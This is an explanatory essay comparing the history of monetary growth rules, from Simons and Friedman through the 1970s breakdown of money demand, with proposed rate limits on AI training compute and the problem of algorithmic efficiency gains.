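# Monetary growth rules and their breakdown as a precedent for rate-based AI limits

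## What a growth-rate limit measures and what it is meant to govern

Under a monetary growth rule, a central bank lets the money supply grow at a rate fixed in advance. Economists developed the idea from the 1930s onwards, and during the 1970s the central banks of the United States, Britain, Canada and several other countries adopted targets for money growth, chiefly to bring down inflation. Most of them later abandoned the targets. As Bordo recounts in *The Future of Monetarism after Milton Friedman* (2026), new financial products and deregulation disrupted the relation between money and spending that the banks had relied on, they missed their targets by significant margins, and they went back to steering the economy through interest rates.

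Some people who worry about the risks of artificial intelligence want to limit how fast AI advances, a policy known as pacing. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that capabilities should improve slowly enough for work on preventing the risks to keep up. Such a limit could apply to training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. But better methods let developers get more out of each operation, much as changes in banking altered how much spending each dollar of measured money supported.

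Both kinds of rule limit one thing in order to control another. A central bank targets money growth to keep prices stable. *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, describes the pace of AI progress as an imperfect proxy for the real goal, which is lower risk. How well each rule serves its purpose depends on the link between what it limits and what it is meant to control, and simple arithmetic describes that link in both cases.

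### Money, velocity and spending

Economists write the link between money and spending as the equation of exchange:

M × V = P × Y

M is the money supply. Statisticians measure it with a monetary aggregate, a defined total such as M1 (cash and checking deposits), M2 (M1 plus savings-type deposits) or Britain's broader £M3. Y is real output, the goods and services the economy produces in a year, valued at base-year prices. P is the price level, an index of current prices relative to those of the base year. P times Y is therefore total spending at current prices, or nominal spending. V is velocity, the average number of times a unit of money is spent on these goods and services in a year.

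The textbook chapter *Monetary Policy and the Equation of Exchange* gives US figures for the second quarter of 2008. M2 was $7,635 billion, the price index was 1.22, and real output was $11,727 billion at an annual rate. Multiplying the price index by real output gives nominal spending of about $14,307 billion, and dividing that by M2 gives a velocity of 1.87. This velocity is calculated from published statistics, not measured by tracking dollars as they change hands, and a different monetary aggregate would give a different figure.

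Velocity also changes. For 2005, Saylor Academy's *The Quantity Theory of Money* divides spending of about $13 trillion by an M2 of $6.5 trillion to get a velocity of 2. On these figures, velocity fell by roughly 6% in about three years, and anyone who set a path for money in 2005 to meet a spending goal would have had to foresee that fall.

Growth rules need the equation in terms of growth rates, which Open Textbooks for Hong Kong gives as:

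money growth + velocity growth = inflation + real growth

For percentages this is an approximation, and a close one when the changes are small. Suppose that a central bank exactly meets its target of 5% money growth and real output grows by 3%. Inflation then depends on velocity. If velocity is constant, prices rise by 2%. If velocity falls by 2%, spending grows by only 3% and prices don't rise. If velocity rises by 4%, spending grows by 9% and prices rise by 6%.

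The equation is always true because velocity is defined as nominal spending divided by money. An essay from AIER, the American Institute for Economic Research, calls the equation a tautology for this reason. A growth rule also assumes that velocity is predictable, and that assumption can be false. Another AIER essay traces the historical dispute over this assumption to John Maynard Keynes, who argued in his *General Theory* that people's demand to hold money could grow without limit when uncertainty is high. Higher demand for money lowers velocity because, as Econlib's *How the Quantity Theory of Money Helps Us Understand Financial Markets* explains, people who want larger cash and bank balances spend money more slowly after receiving it.

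Milton Friedman, the economist most closely associated with growth rules, allowed velocity to change. In Bordo's summary, his theory rested on a stable long-run demand for money, meaning one that depended on a few variables such as wealth, long-run income and the returns on the main assets. Velocity only had to move with those variables in a regular way. His k-percent rule, a fixed growth rule for money, would have money grow fast enough to finance real growth, after adjusting for the long-run trend in velocity. Lasting damage comes from unforeseen drift, a persistent change in the ratio between the quantity a rule measures and the outcome its designers want to govern. Short-run changes in velocity do no such damage because high and low years roughly offset each other.

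### Compute, efficiency and effective compute

Language models use computation at three stages. During pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large body of writing. During reinforcement learning, which follows, developers give the model tasks and adjust it towards responses that score well. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) lists solving science problems and writing code among the skills that models learn at this stage. Inference-time computation is what the finished model does each time it answers, and doing more of it can often improve the answer.

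Training compute covers pretraining and reinforcement learning. Anyone who knows a model's design and the length of its training can calculate it. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* adds the operations in one forward pass, where the model makes a prediction, to those in one backward pass, which calculates how to correct the model, and multiplies the sum by the number of passes in training. Pretraining a large language model takes about six operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) per token (a fragment of text), a rule of thumb that Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) use in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*. Pretraining a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) gives this ease of measurement as one of the main reasons to base regulation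 on compute.

Algorithmic efficiency is how much performance a unit of training compute buys, relative to a reference year. It rises when, as Heim and Pilz put it in *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, better algorithms cut the number of operations needed to train a model to a given level of performance. The second piece of arithmetic is then:

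effective compute = training compute × algorithmic efficiency

*Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) gives an early estimate of effective compute, the computation it would have taken to reach 2018 performance by enlarging 2012 models, with more data and some tuning but no better methods. Between those years, the compute used in the largest training runs grew 300,000-fold and efficiency grew 25-fold. Multiplying the two gives a 7.5-million-fold increase in effective compute.

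The growth rates of compute and efficiency add, just as those of money and velocity do. Growth is usually measured in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. The compute of the largest runs grew by about 5.5 orders of magnitude, efficiency by 1.4 and effective compute by 6.9. Hernandez and Brown called this calculation more speculative than the rest of their paper, with reason. They took the factor of 25 for efficiency from image classifiers that matched AlexNet, a landmark system of 2012, and applied it to the largest experiments in every field. They thought the factor was probably too low. Their method compares the compute needed to reach a level of performance that some system has already reached, so it misses whatever first made that performance possible.

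Effective compute is still an input. To get from there to what a model can do takes one more step, and Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, write it out for one measure of capability, the length of the software tasks that AI agents complete half the time. In their model

growth of task length = e × (growth of training compute + growth of efficiency)

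where e is the percentage by which task length rises when training compute rises by 1% and methods stay the same. They find e roughly constant within two families of models, though they do not regard that evidence as decisive.

The two formulas come from separate literatures, and the pairing of their terms below is an analogy.

| Monetary policy | AI development | How anyone knows its value |
|---|---|---|
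| Money supply (M) | Training compute | By counting |
| Velocity (V) | Algorithmic efficiency | By inference from outcomes |
| Nominal spending (M × V) | Effective compute | Spending from national accounts; effective compute from estimates of efficiency |

The middle row matters most for a growth limit. Economists calculate velocity after the fact by dividing spending by money, and researchers likewise estimate efficiency from the results of models that developers have already trained. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes two ways to do this: finding a later model that matches an earlier one with less compute, or comparing the capabilities of earlier and later models trained on the same budget. Ho and colleagues instead fitted a formula to about 231 language models. In the formula, a model's errors shrink as its parameters and training data grow, and the same number of parameters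 and amount of data reduce errors more with each passing year. The size of that yearly effect is their estimate of efficiency growth. Like velocity, it is a residual, so it includes anything else that improved over time and that the other terms don't capture.

A residual of this kind may not reduce to one number. *GATE* (2025), which presents an economic model, gives the example of an innovation that halves the compute needed for a small AI model but cuts it tenfold for a vastly larger one. Efficiency has then doubled or risen tenfold, depending on the AI model's size.

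Sources also differ on what the term covers. Ho and colleagues count only improvements in pretraining and leave out later gains from fine-tuning or from prompting a model to reason in steps. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) counts those gains and better use of inference-time computation, and it also includes better chips and more of them in effective compute. The comparison with velocity needs a definition that excludes chips, because more and better chips already show up as more training compute.

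### Ceilings, rates and what to limit

A ceiling sets a level that nobody may exceed. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a treaty that caps the compute in a training run. Inspectors would check compliance by tracking AI chips and their use. A rate limit lets the permitted level rise, but no faster than a set rate. *The 0.2 OOMs/year target*, a 2023 post on the forum LessWrong, proposes limiting the growth of AI training runs to 0.2 orders of magnitude a year, or 58% a year, which is a factor of 100 in a decade.

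A rate limit needs a starting point as well as a rate. The post's limit starts at 10²⁴ operations in 2022, which permits 6.3 × 10²⁴ in 2026 and 10²⁵ in 2027. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, took an estimated 2.8 × 10²⁵ operations and would have had to wait until 2029, so for its first years the limit would have worked as a ban on anything larger than GPT-4. The early date was deliberate, because if the path began on the day of an agreement, anyone who wanted a looser limit would have a reason to delay the negotiations. One reader preferred a moratorium until understanding of AI had progressed, and objected that climate targets, on which the post modeled its limit, do not allow a fixed rise in temperature every decade.

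A "speed limit" on AI does not always cap a growth rate. Amodei lists speed limits among his principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), but the measure that Anthropic adopted under that name only delays one use of each new frontier model. The company waits 14 days before using the model to improve future AI, as The Straits Times reported in *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026).

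A ceiling or rate limit on raw training compute does not cover efficiency gains. Under a ceiling, the most capable model a developer can train within the rules therefore improves every year, and *The Closing Window* (2026) concludes that governments would have to keep lowering the threshold. Under a rate limit, growth in efficiency multiplies growth in compute. If training compute grows by the permitted 58% a year and efficiency triples each year (an illustrative figure), effective compute grows 4.7-fold a year. This can happen without any cheating by developers. *Training Compute Thresholds* treats efficiency gains as natural progress and distinguishes them from attempts to get round a rule.

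A compute limit might also slow efficiency gains, because researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, and experiments take compute. Whitfill and colleagues build this into their model, in which halving the growth of all research compute also halves the growth of task length. But the result assumes that compute is the only bottleneck in research, which they acknowledge is contestable, and it concerns all of a company's research compute. A limit on the size of single training runs would not restrict smaller experiments. Some gains also seem to need little compute. In tests on small language models, *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) found that a combination of such improvements was equivalent to using up to 3.5 times as much compute. These tests show that the effect exists, but models that small are a poor guide to its size at the frontier.

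If efficiency grew at a steady, known rate, a limit on raw compute could still work. Regulators would subtract that rate from the growth they were willing to accept, as Friedman's rule adjusted for the trend in velocity. Without such a trend, they could instead limit effective compute directly. The LessWrong post leans towards this option and suggests a measure called the effective training footprint. When an innovation divides the compute needed for a given score by some factor, the footprint of every model that uses the innovation is multiplied by the same factor.

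A limit on effective compute counts efficiency gains toward the total, which makes it much stricter than it looks. If effective compute may grow by 58% a year and efficiency triples, raw training compute has to shrink by nearly half every year. The limit also requires an estimate of how fast efficiency is improving, and the 95% confidence interval of Ho and colleagues runs from a doubling every 5 months to one every 14. The same limit would require developers to cut their training compute by about an eighth each year at the slow end of that range and by about 70% at the fast end. Developers would have a strong incentive to argue for the slow end, and they know more about their own methods than any regulator does.

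One proposal in the comments under *The 0.2 OOMs/year target* is for regulators to track algorithmic improvement with a basket of benchmarks, much as economists measure inflation by pricing a basket of goods. Regulators would limit training compute directly and adjust the limit as scores rose. The limit's effectiveness would then depend on how well the basket measured improvement, and one commenter soon objected that developers could branch out into new kinds of problem that the basket did not yet cover.

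## The case for a fixed rate of money growth, 1936 to 1970

In the 1930s economists faced a similar choice between a rule that fixed the quantity of money and one that tied policy to a price index. Henry Simons, who taught at the University of Chicago, weighed the two in *Rules versus Authorities in Monetary Policy* (1936). He wanted the government to commit to a definite rule because businesses cannot plan well if they have to guess what the monetary authorities will do next.

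The simplest rule was to hold the quantity of money constant. Simons saw that velocity could upset it, because people hoard money when business is bad and run down their balances when it recovers. People can also hold other assets instead of money, such as short-term loans they can quickly turn into cash. If the government fixed the quantity of money, these substitutes might spread and fluctuate more. Simons thought limits on issuing bank notes had probably hastened the growth of checking accounts in the same way.

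Simons went back and forth between the two rules, but he and his Chicago colleagues became known for the price-stability rule. Dellas and Tavlas (2016) trace the debate over monetary rules back at least to their proposal. Simons also wanted to rebuild the banking system so that banks held reserves equal to 100% of deposits. When banks keep only a fraction of their deposits in cash and many depositors withdraw at once, banks call in loans to find the money, and the total of currency and deposits shrinks. With full reserves, a withdrawal would turn deposits into currency and leave the total unchanged. Weintraub, in *What Type of Monetary Rule?*, quotes Simons's warning that if wages and prices were very rigid, even an ideal financial structure could not prevent serious disturbances to production and employment.

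### From Simons to Friedman

Milton Friedman had been Simons's student and began from a similar position. In 1948 he proposed that the government create money to cover its budget deficits and withdraw money when it ran a surplus. Falling tax receipts widen deficits in recessions, so the money supply would have grown then without anyone deciding to increase it. He also adopted Simons's proposal for 100% reserves. Lothian and Tavlas (2016), in *How Friedman and Schwartz Became Monetarists*, use letters and unpublished papers to reconstruct how he moved away from this position.

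In a lecture at Wabash College in June 1956, Friedman proposed a much simpler rule, under which the stock of money would grow by 4% a year. He thought the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, would have done better in perhaps 90% of months by following it. In 1958 he put the idea to Congress, with a range of 3 to 5%. HET Website's *Monetarist Economic Policy* names James Angell in the 1930s and Clark Warburton in 1952 as earlier advocates of constant growth. Lothian and Tavlas found that Warburton's letters to Friedman in 1951 probably drew his attention to the Federal Reserve's part in the Great Depression.

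The statistical record that Friedman assembled with the economist Anna Schwartz persuaded him. By 1956 they had annual figures for the money supply from 1879 and monthly figures from 1917. In each of the five worst contractions in that period, the money supply turned down before the economy did. The money supply fell by 35.9% between June 1929 and March 1933, compared with 5.5% in the next largest fall among the five.

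Timing does not prove that money was the cause, since banks and borrowers might cut back because they see a recession coming. Friedman and Schwartz answered that the same pattern had appeared under very different monetary systems. The United States had a gold standard and no central bank in 1893 and 1907, and the Federal Reserve in 1920 and 1929. The stock of money had changed for different reasons in these episodes, but spending had fallen each time. This evidence also explains much of the difference between Friedman's rule and his teacher's. According to *In Old Chicago*, the two men chose different rules because they disagreed about how stable long-run economic relationships are.

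### The Federal Reserve's record and the case against discretion

Friedman set out his rule at length in a 1960 book, *A Program for Monetary Stability*, and told the history behind it in a 1962 talk, published under the same title (Friedman, 1965). Up to the fall of 1930, he said, the United States was in an ordinary recession and the money supply had fallen by about 3%. Then banks began to fail. In December 1930 the Bank of the United States, a New York commercial bank with about $200 million in deposits, collapsed, and depositors elsewhere rushed to withdraw cash. George Harrison, the head of the New York Federal Reserve Bank, wanted to supply banks with cash by buying government bonds (open-market operations), but a committee of twelve, recently enlarged from five, repeatedly vetoed him.

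When Britain left the gold standard in September 1931, the Federal Reserve sharply raised the interest rate it charged banks. Over the next six months, about 10% of American banks went out of business and deposits fell by about 15%. The Federal Reserve did not buy bonds on a large scale until the spring of 1932, when it bought about a billion dollars' worth under pressure from Congress. It stopped two weeks after Congress adjourned.

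By Friedman's figures, the money supply fell by a third over the whole contraction and the nation's money income fell by half. He thought it inconceivable that income could have halved with a constant money supply, though he allowed that there might still have been a severe recession. The equation of exchange gives a rough idea of how severe. With money down by a third and spending down by half, velocity fell by a quarter. The same fall in velocity with a constant money supply would have cut spending by a quarter. The outcome would have been milder only if the bank failures had also caused part of the fall in velocity, which is plausible, since they gave people good reason to hoard cash.

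Friedman blamed a system that gave so few people so much power, and thought that able and public-spirited officials might have made the same mistakes. His broader case against discretion, in *The Role of Monetary Policy* (Friedman, 1968), did not depend on anything as extreme as the Depression. He argued that officials respond to current conditions, but their actions affect the economy six to fifteen months later. Seeing little effect at first, they press harder, and the full effect arrives after conditions have changed. His recent example was 1966. He thought the Federal Reserve was right to slow money growth early that year, though at least a year late, but slowed it too sharply. He thought it was also right to reverse course at the end of the year, but it then let money grow even faster than before the slowdown.

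*Making Milton Friedman's Monetarism Relevant Again* (Hetzel, 2025) quotes a *Newsweek* column in which Friedman attacked a Federal Reserve governor for saying the Fed would set policy "day by day, in the light of economic conditions as they emerge." Friedman considered this a formula for bad policy, because the conditions that matter are those when the policy takes effect.

A central bank that could forecast well could avoid this difficulty by acting a year early, so Friedman also had to argue that nobody knew enough to do this. His main example was the natural rate of unemployment, the level to which unemployment returns once people's expectations have caught up with actual inflation. If a central bank tries to hold unemployment below that level, inflation keeps rising. Yet economists had no accurate way to estimate the natural rate, and it changes over time. Forder argues in *What was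 the message of Friedman's Presidential Address* that the main purpose of the 1968 lecture was to make this case for rules, although most economists remember it as an attack on the supposed trade-off between unemployment and inflation. Friedman still accepted that monetary policy could help offset a major disturbance, such as a very large budget deficit, when the danger was clear.

In 1951 Friedman also doubted that the government would choose wise people to run the Federal Reserve, or leave them in charge if it did, since wisdom in this job often means doing the opposite of everyone else. Lothian and Tavlas report that he therefore wanted Congress to write the rule into law. The history he told gives this argument only mixed support, because in 1932 pressure from Congress pushed the Federal Reserve into the policy he thought was right.

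These arguments would also support Simons's price-level rule. Friedman agreed that prices mattered more than the quantity of money, but he thought a central bank should target something it could control, and its actions affected prices only indirectly and after an unpredictable delay. Hetzel (2017), in *What Remains of Milton Friedman's Monetarism?*, quotes the 1960 book as saying that over short periods the link between money and prices was "too loose and too imperfectly known" to make price stability the objective. A central bank told to keep prices stable would still have to judge when to act and how strongly, and Friedman wanted to remove that discretion. He added that better knowledge might one day change this conclusion.

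### Four percent a year

Friedman's number comes from rearranging the growth form of the equation of exchange:

money growth = inflation + real growth − velocity growth

He wanted prices of final products to be roughly stable, so inflation is zero. Output had grown by about 3% a year over the long run. If velocity had no trend, money would also have to grow by 3%, the bottom of his range. But velocity had tended to fall by about 1% a year, as people held more money relative to their incomes, and money had to grow by an extra 1% to make up for it:

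0% + 3% − (−1%) = 4%

The range of 3 to 5% allows for some error in both estimates.

The figure also depends on what counts as money. Friedman's range applied to currency plus all deposits in commercial banks, including time deposits, which are savings-type accounts. He recommended a slightly lower rate for a narrower total of currency and checking deposits. Lothian and Tavlas explain that he and Schwartz chose the broad total because it had the closest statistical relationship to income. Friedman and Schwartz saw that this was somewhat circular, since they needed a definition of money to do the research that would show which definition was best. They therefore started with a provisional definition and refined it as they learned more.

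Friedman treated all these numbers as tentative. In the 1962 talk he suggested growth of a third of 1% a month or a twelfth of 1% a week, which compound to about 4.1% and 4.4% a year. In 1968 he mentioned work in progress that pointed to about 2% for the broad total, which would make prices fall slowly and so reward people for holding money. He thought the exact rate, and even the choice of aggregate, mattered less than adopting "some stated and known rate."

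His reason was that surprises do more damage than steady inflation or deflation. If everyone expects prices to rise by 1% a year, employers and workers can allow for it in wages, and lenders can allow for it in interest rates. He found an example in the 1890s, when Americans were fighting over whether to base the dollar on gold or silver. He believed the country would have done better if it had firmly adopted silver in 1879, or if everyone had been certain it would stay on gold. Doubt about which metal would back the dollar led investors to move their money abroad.

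This argument holds even if the rule sets the wrong rate of money growth, as long as the error is constant. If the rule assumes that velocity falls 1% a year but velocity actually has no trend, 4% money growth produces about 1% inflation, and people get used to it. The argument fails if the trend in velocity changes, because inflation then changes in a way the public cannot foresee from the announced rate.

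A smaller problem, already visible in 1962, was that shifts between types of deposit could distort the monetary figures. The law barred banks from paying interest on checking deposits and capped what they could pay on time deposits. After regulators raised the cap in December 1961, time deposits grew so fast that Friedman complained the figures had become very difficult to read. When people move money from checking to savings accounts, the narrow total falls and the broad one doesn't, although their ability to spend has hardly changed. Friedman blamed the regulations and suggested that Congress abolish them, or that the Federal Reserve set the cap at 20%, too high to affect anyone.

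### When a money target works better than an interest-rate target

Critics objected that a fixed rule would leave the central bank unable to respond to events. In a debate published in 1969, Walter Heller, formerly President Kennedy's chief economic adviser, compared such a rule to locking a car's steering on a winding road. A central bank can fix the quantity of money and let interest rates move, or fix an interest rate and supply as much money as people want at that rate, but it cannot set both independently. In *Optimal Choice of Monetary Policy Instruments in a Simple Stochastic Macro Model* (1970), William Poole, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, asked which choice would keep national income closer to the desired level.

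In an economy without surprises the choice makes no difference, because each quantity of money goes with one interest rate. When there are surprises, the two policies have different effects, which depend on where the surprise occurs. Suppose, for example, that a rise of one percentage point in the interest rate reduces spending and the amount of money people want to hold by $10 billion each, and that every extra dollar of spending makes people want to hold one more dollar of money.

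Now businesses become more optimistic and decide to invest an extra $10 billion. If the central bank holds the interest rate fixed, it has to supply the additional money this activity requires, and spending rises by the full $10 billion. If it holds the quantity of money fixed, people compete for the existing stock and the interest rate rises by half a point. This discourages $5 billion of spending, so the net increase is only $5 billion.

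In another year, businesses' plans are unchanged, but people want $10 billion more in their bank accounts. If the central bank fixes the quantity of money, the interest rate again rises by half a point and spending needlessly falls by $5 billion. If it fixes the interest rate instead, it supplies the $10 billion and spending stays the same.

| Surprise | Change in spending with a fixed interest rate | Change in spending with a fixed quantity of money |
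|---|---|---|
| Businesses invest $10 billion more | +$10 billion | +$5 billion |
| People want to hold $10 billion more money | None | −$5 billion |

Poole judged each policy by the average squared distance between actual and desired income. With the numbers above and independent shocks, a fixed quantity of money is better on that measure unless the typical shock to money demand is more than about 1.7 times as large as the typical shock to spending. The threshold depends on how strongly spending and money demand respond to interest rates, and Poole gives a general formula for it.

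When money is fixed, velocity changes in both rows of the table, because spending changes and the quantity of money does not. In the investment boom, velocity rises with spending, but the fixed quantity of money still damps the boom. Changes in velocity therefore count against a money target only when they happen because people have changed how much money they want to hold.

Poole leaned towards money as the starting point. He noted an argument that economists understood the demand for money much better than they understood spending, which would make shocks to money demand smaller than shocks to spending. But he warned that the better instrument could change if the shocks or the economy's responses changed. *Optimal Choice of Monetary Policy Instruments in a Macroeconometric Model* later tested the two instruments in a detailed statistical model of the US economy and found them about equally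 good at stabilizing output. Stock prices and some components of output varied much more when the central bank fixed the quantity of money.

Poole also doubted that policy should be fixed permanently. His model has no long-run growth, so the equivalent of Friedman's rule is a constant money supply. Poole found that a policy that responds each period to past income did better than this, and he thought it might do so even if the central bank got it somewhat wrong. He suggested starting from a fixed quantity and departing from it cautiously. He also questioned part of Friedman's evidence on lags. Friedman had observed that the delay between turning points in money and in income varied a great deal. In Poole's model, random shocks produce the same variation even though the effect of money never changes.

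Poole's results do not settle the dispute, because he assumed that the central bank knows how strongly the economy responds to its actions, and Friedman argued that it doesn't.

### What the rule assumed

Poole also assumed that a central bank can set the money supply exactly. The Federal Reserve directly controls only currency and the reserves that banks hold with it, which Friedman called high-powered money. Banks and their customers determine how many dollars of deposits there are for each dollar of high-powered money. Between 1929 and 1933, high-powered money rose by about a fifth while the money supply fell by a third. If the ratio of the money supply to high-powered money had fallen as far whatever the Federal Reserve did, it would have had to increase high-powered money by about 80% to keep the money supply constant. Friedman believed that deposit insurance, which began in 1934, had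 removed the cause of such panics. He still expected some technical difficulty in keeping to his rule. To make this easier, he wanted to end the Federal Reserve's loans to banks and its power to change their reserve requirements.

Controlling the quantity of money would have been of little use without predictable velocity. In 1968 Friedman, who later came to doubt money targets himself, wrote that the demand for money was "highly stable" apart from the effects of monetary policy, and he called this partly an empirical judgment. Because he believed this, he worried less about the substitutes for money that had troubled Simons. By the early 1960s savings and loan associations were growing faster than commercial banks, and some economists wanted to put them under the Federal Reserve's control. Friedman saw no need, since the Federal Reserve's power came from its monopoly on high-powered money.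 That is a good reason to think it could still control the quantity of money in commercial banks, but we cannot infer from it how much spending a given quantity would support once people kept more of their savings elsewhere.

The rule also depended on the link between money and spending holding after a central bank began to rely on it. Friedman's best evidence was that the link had held under several monetary systems, but the authorities in those systems had never kept an announced monetary total on a steady path. Simons's example of bank notes and checking accounts suggested that a limit could change what people used as money, a problem later known as Goodhart's law.

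## The first signs that money demand was shifting, 1971 to 1979

Economists could test Friedman's belief that the demand for money was highly stable by using money demand equations, which take a few figures, mainly income and interest rates, and predict how much money people hold. Velocity is spending divided by money, so an equation that predicts money at a given level of spending also predicts velocity.

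Such equations fitted American and British data well until the early 1970s. The British ones began to fail in late 1971 and the American ones in 1974. In Britain people held more broad money than the equations predicted, so its velocity was lower than expected. In the United States they held less narrow money, so its velocity was higher.

### How a money demand equation works

A firm earns no interest on the money in its checking account, so it keeps spare funds in securities and sells some when it has bills to pay. Each sale costs a fee, or at least some trouble. In the simplest theory, the cheapest average balance for the firm to hold is

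M = √(bT / 2r)

where T is the value of its payments over the year, r is the interest rate on the securities and b is the cost of each sale. Higher interest rates reduce the balance, and so does anything that makes it cheaper to move funds. If b halves, the firm needs 29% less money for the same payments.

Economists had no good measure of b and usually assumed that it was constant after inflation. Stephen Goldfeld, in *The Case of the Missing Money* (1976), called this "an exercise in handwaving." Goldfeld, an economist at Princeton University, had relied on the same assumption in 1973, when he published an equation of this kind for the United States. With b left out, the money people want to hold is

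ln m* = a₁ + a₂ ln y + a₃ ln r

where m* is desired money and y is output, both adjusted for inflation. Because the equation is in logarithms, a₂ is the percentage by which desired money rises when output rises by 1%, and a₃ is the corresponding figure for the interest rate. Goldfeld used two interest rates, one on savings-type deposits and one on commercial paper, which is short-term company debt.

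People take time to adjust their balances. In a second equation, they close a fixed share, γ, of the gap between actual and desired money each quarter:

ln mₜ − ln mₜ₋₁ = γ (ln m*ₜ − ln mₜ₋₁)

### The missing money

Goldfeld fitted his equation to quarterly figures for M1 from 1952 to 1973 and then forecast the next ten quarters, using actual output and interest rates. Each forecast started from the previous forecast instead of the actual money stock, so errors could build up.

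| Quarter | Actual M1 (billions of 1972 dollars) | Forecast M1 | Forecast too high by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974, first | 244.4 | 245.6 | 0.5% |
| 1974, fourth | 232.3 | 241.8 | 4.1% |
| 1975, fourth | 226.1 | 245.4 | 8.5% |
| 1976, second | 227.9 | 250.3 | 9.8% |

By the last quarter the gap was nearly $30 billion at current prices, and each dollar of M1 was supporting about 10% more spending than the equation implied. In an earlier ten-quarter test, with data up to mid-1971, the final error had been only 2.6%. Goldfeld's equation had overstated money in previous recessions, but by far less. High interest rates could not explain the gap either, since Enzler, Paulus and Johnson (1976), in *Some Problems of Money Demand*, found that velocity had risen unusually fast in the recovery while short-term rates were flat or falling.

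The equation still predicted currency fairly well, so the shortfall was in checking accounts. Businesses held only about 30% of M1 but accounted for just over half of the shortfall, which suggested that companies had become better at managing their cash. Past interest rates might have caused that even though current ones hadn't. When rates are very high, a company has good reason to set up a system for moving idle cash into securities, and it keeps the system when rates fall.

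To test this idea, Goldfeld added the previous peak in interest rates and the value of checks written to his equation. The best version cut the error for mid-1976 from 8.7% to 2.2%, but he called the improvement a "mirage of an explanation." When he checked how the new equation would have forecast earlier years, it did worse than the old one in six of eight tests, so nobody in 1973 would have had reason to prefer it.

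New kinds of account explained some of the gap. Negotiable order of withdrawal (NOW) accounts paid interest and let customers write what were in effect checks. They grew from about $200 million in mid-1974 to $1.6 billion in the third quarter of 1976. In November 1975 regulators began allowing businesses to hold savings deposits, and within a year these exceeded $6.5 billion. Goldfeld guessed that about $4 billion of the growth in such accounts had come out of checking deposits. He attributed roughly another $1 billion to companies that had repaid bank loans and no longer needed to keep the minimum balances that went with them. In total, he could explain about a fifth of the error.

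Other innovations were harder to see in the statistics. Under an automatic-investment arrangement, a bank swept a company's spare balance out of its checking account at the end of the day, often by borrowing the money from the company overnight. In one common form, the repurchase agreement, the bank sold the company a government security in the evening and bought it back the next morning at a slightly higher price. The company could spend the money the next day, but the money was not counted in M1 overnight. A company with an overdraft facility could also keep less in its checking account, even if it never used the facility, because it no longer feared bouncing a check.

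Goldfeld also tried an equation from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis that predicts spending directly from money and the government's budget, which is closer to the relationship a growth rule relies on. By mid-1976 the M1 version understated annual national spending by $75 billion when he fitted it to data up to 1973, and by $124 billion when he fitted it to data up to 1972.

An equation for M2 did much better, with an error of only 0.8%, and the Federal Reserve was already giving M2 more weight. Goldfeld thought the result was too good, because some of the missing money had probably gone into assets outside M2 and the M2 equation should have shown a shortfall too. By Poole's reasoning, larger shocks to money demand favored an interest-rate target, and Goldfeld wanted the Federal Reserve to move further toward one.

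### Britain's surge in broad money

Britain's trouble followed a September 1971 banking reform called Competition and Credit Control. The reform ended the limits on bank lending that the authorities had imposed since the mid-1960s. It also ended a cartel through which the clearing banks, the large banks that handled most everyday payments, fixed their interest rates on loans and deposits. The Bank of England planned to control credit through interest rates and by requiring all banks to hold a minimum proportion of liquid assets such as Treasury bills.

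Banks began to compete hard for large deposits. By December 1973, when the authorities in effect abandoned the policy, broad money had grown by 72%, according to Needham (2014). Graham Hacche of the Bank of England compared this growth with forecasts from equations he had fitted to pre-reform data. In *The demand for money in the United Kingdom* (1974), he reported that the forecasts for M3, the broad aggregate that included large interest-bearing deposits, were too low in nine of ten quarters, and in eight of those by more than twice the equation's standard error. The M1 equation missed by that much only twice. He started each forecast from the actual money stock, so each error covered only one quarter's growth, and the errors accumulated.

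Charles Goodhart, then an economist at the Bank, had foreseen part of this. *Competition and Credit Control* (Goodhart, 2014) reproduces a warning he wrote in February 1971. He expected people to move large and uncertain amounts between M3 and other assets after the reform, with little effect on the economy, and he wanted the Bank to concentrate on M1. The paper that went to the Treasury contained only a muted version of this advice.

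He had not foreseen that banks would narrow the gap between the interest rates they charged on loans and paid on deposits. Most large companies had both a bank deposit and an overdraft facility. If an overdraft costs 12% and a deposit earns 6%, a company pays its bills from the deposit, but if the deposit earns 11%, it loses little by using the overdraft instead, which increases both lending and M3. At times in 1972 and 1973 deposits paid more than overdrafts cost, so a company could profit by borrowing £1 million and depositing it, which bankers called round-tripping. This added £1 million to M3 without the company buying anything.

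The Bank's controls made this worse. It tried to slow lending by requiring banks to place extra funds, called special deposits, with it. The banks responded by offering higher interest rates on deposits, which further narrowed the gap between the two interest rates.

Goodhart still believes that much of the growth in M3 was artificial, but round-tripping explained only part of the growth. M3 grew at nearly 30% a year in the six months to the autumn of 1973, and bank lending exceeded the official forecast by £890 million. A Treasury note at the time attributed perhaps a third of this excess to round-tripping. The economy was also in an unsustainable boom, and Goodhart agrees that monetary policy had encouraged it. Inflation later peaked at over 25%. The rise in M3 was therefore at least partly a sign of a real problem.

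### The corset

By November 1973 the government wanted to slow money growth without raising interest rates again. Businessmen had told the prime minister, Edward Heath, that they could hardly hold down prices if their borrowing costs rose. Within days Goodhart produced a plan, officially called the supplementary special deposits scheme, which a colleague nicknamed the corset.

The corset limited the growth rate of each bank's interest-bearing deposits. Its first version allowed growth of 8% over six months and 1.5% a month after that. A bank that exceeded the limit had to place part of the excess with the Bank of England at no interest, and the proportion rose in steps from 5% to 50%. At 50%, a bank that raised an extra £100 at 12% interest could lend only £50, and would have had to earn 24% on that £50 to cover the interest. Goodhart wanted to make banks bid less for deposits, so that deposit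 rates would fall relative to lending rates and round-tripping would no longer be profitable.

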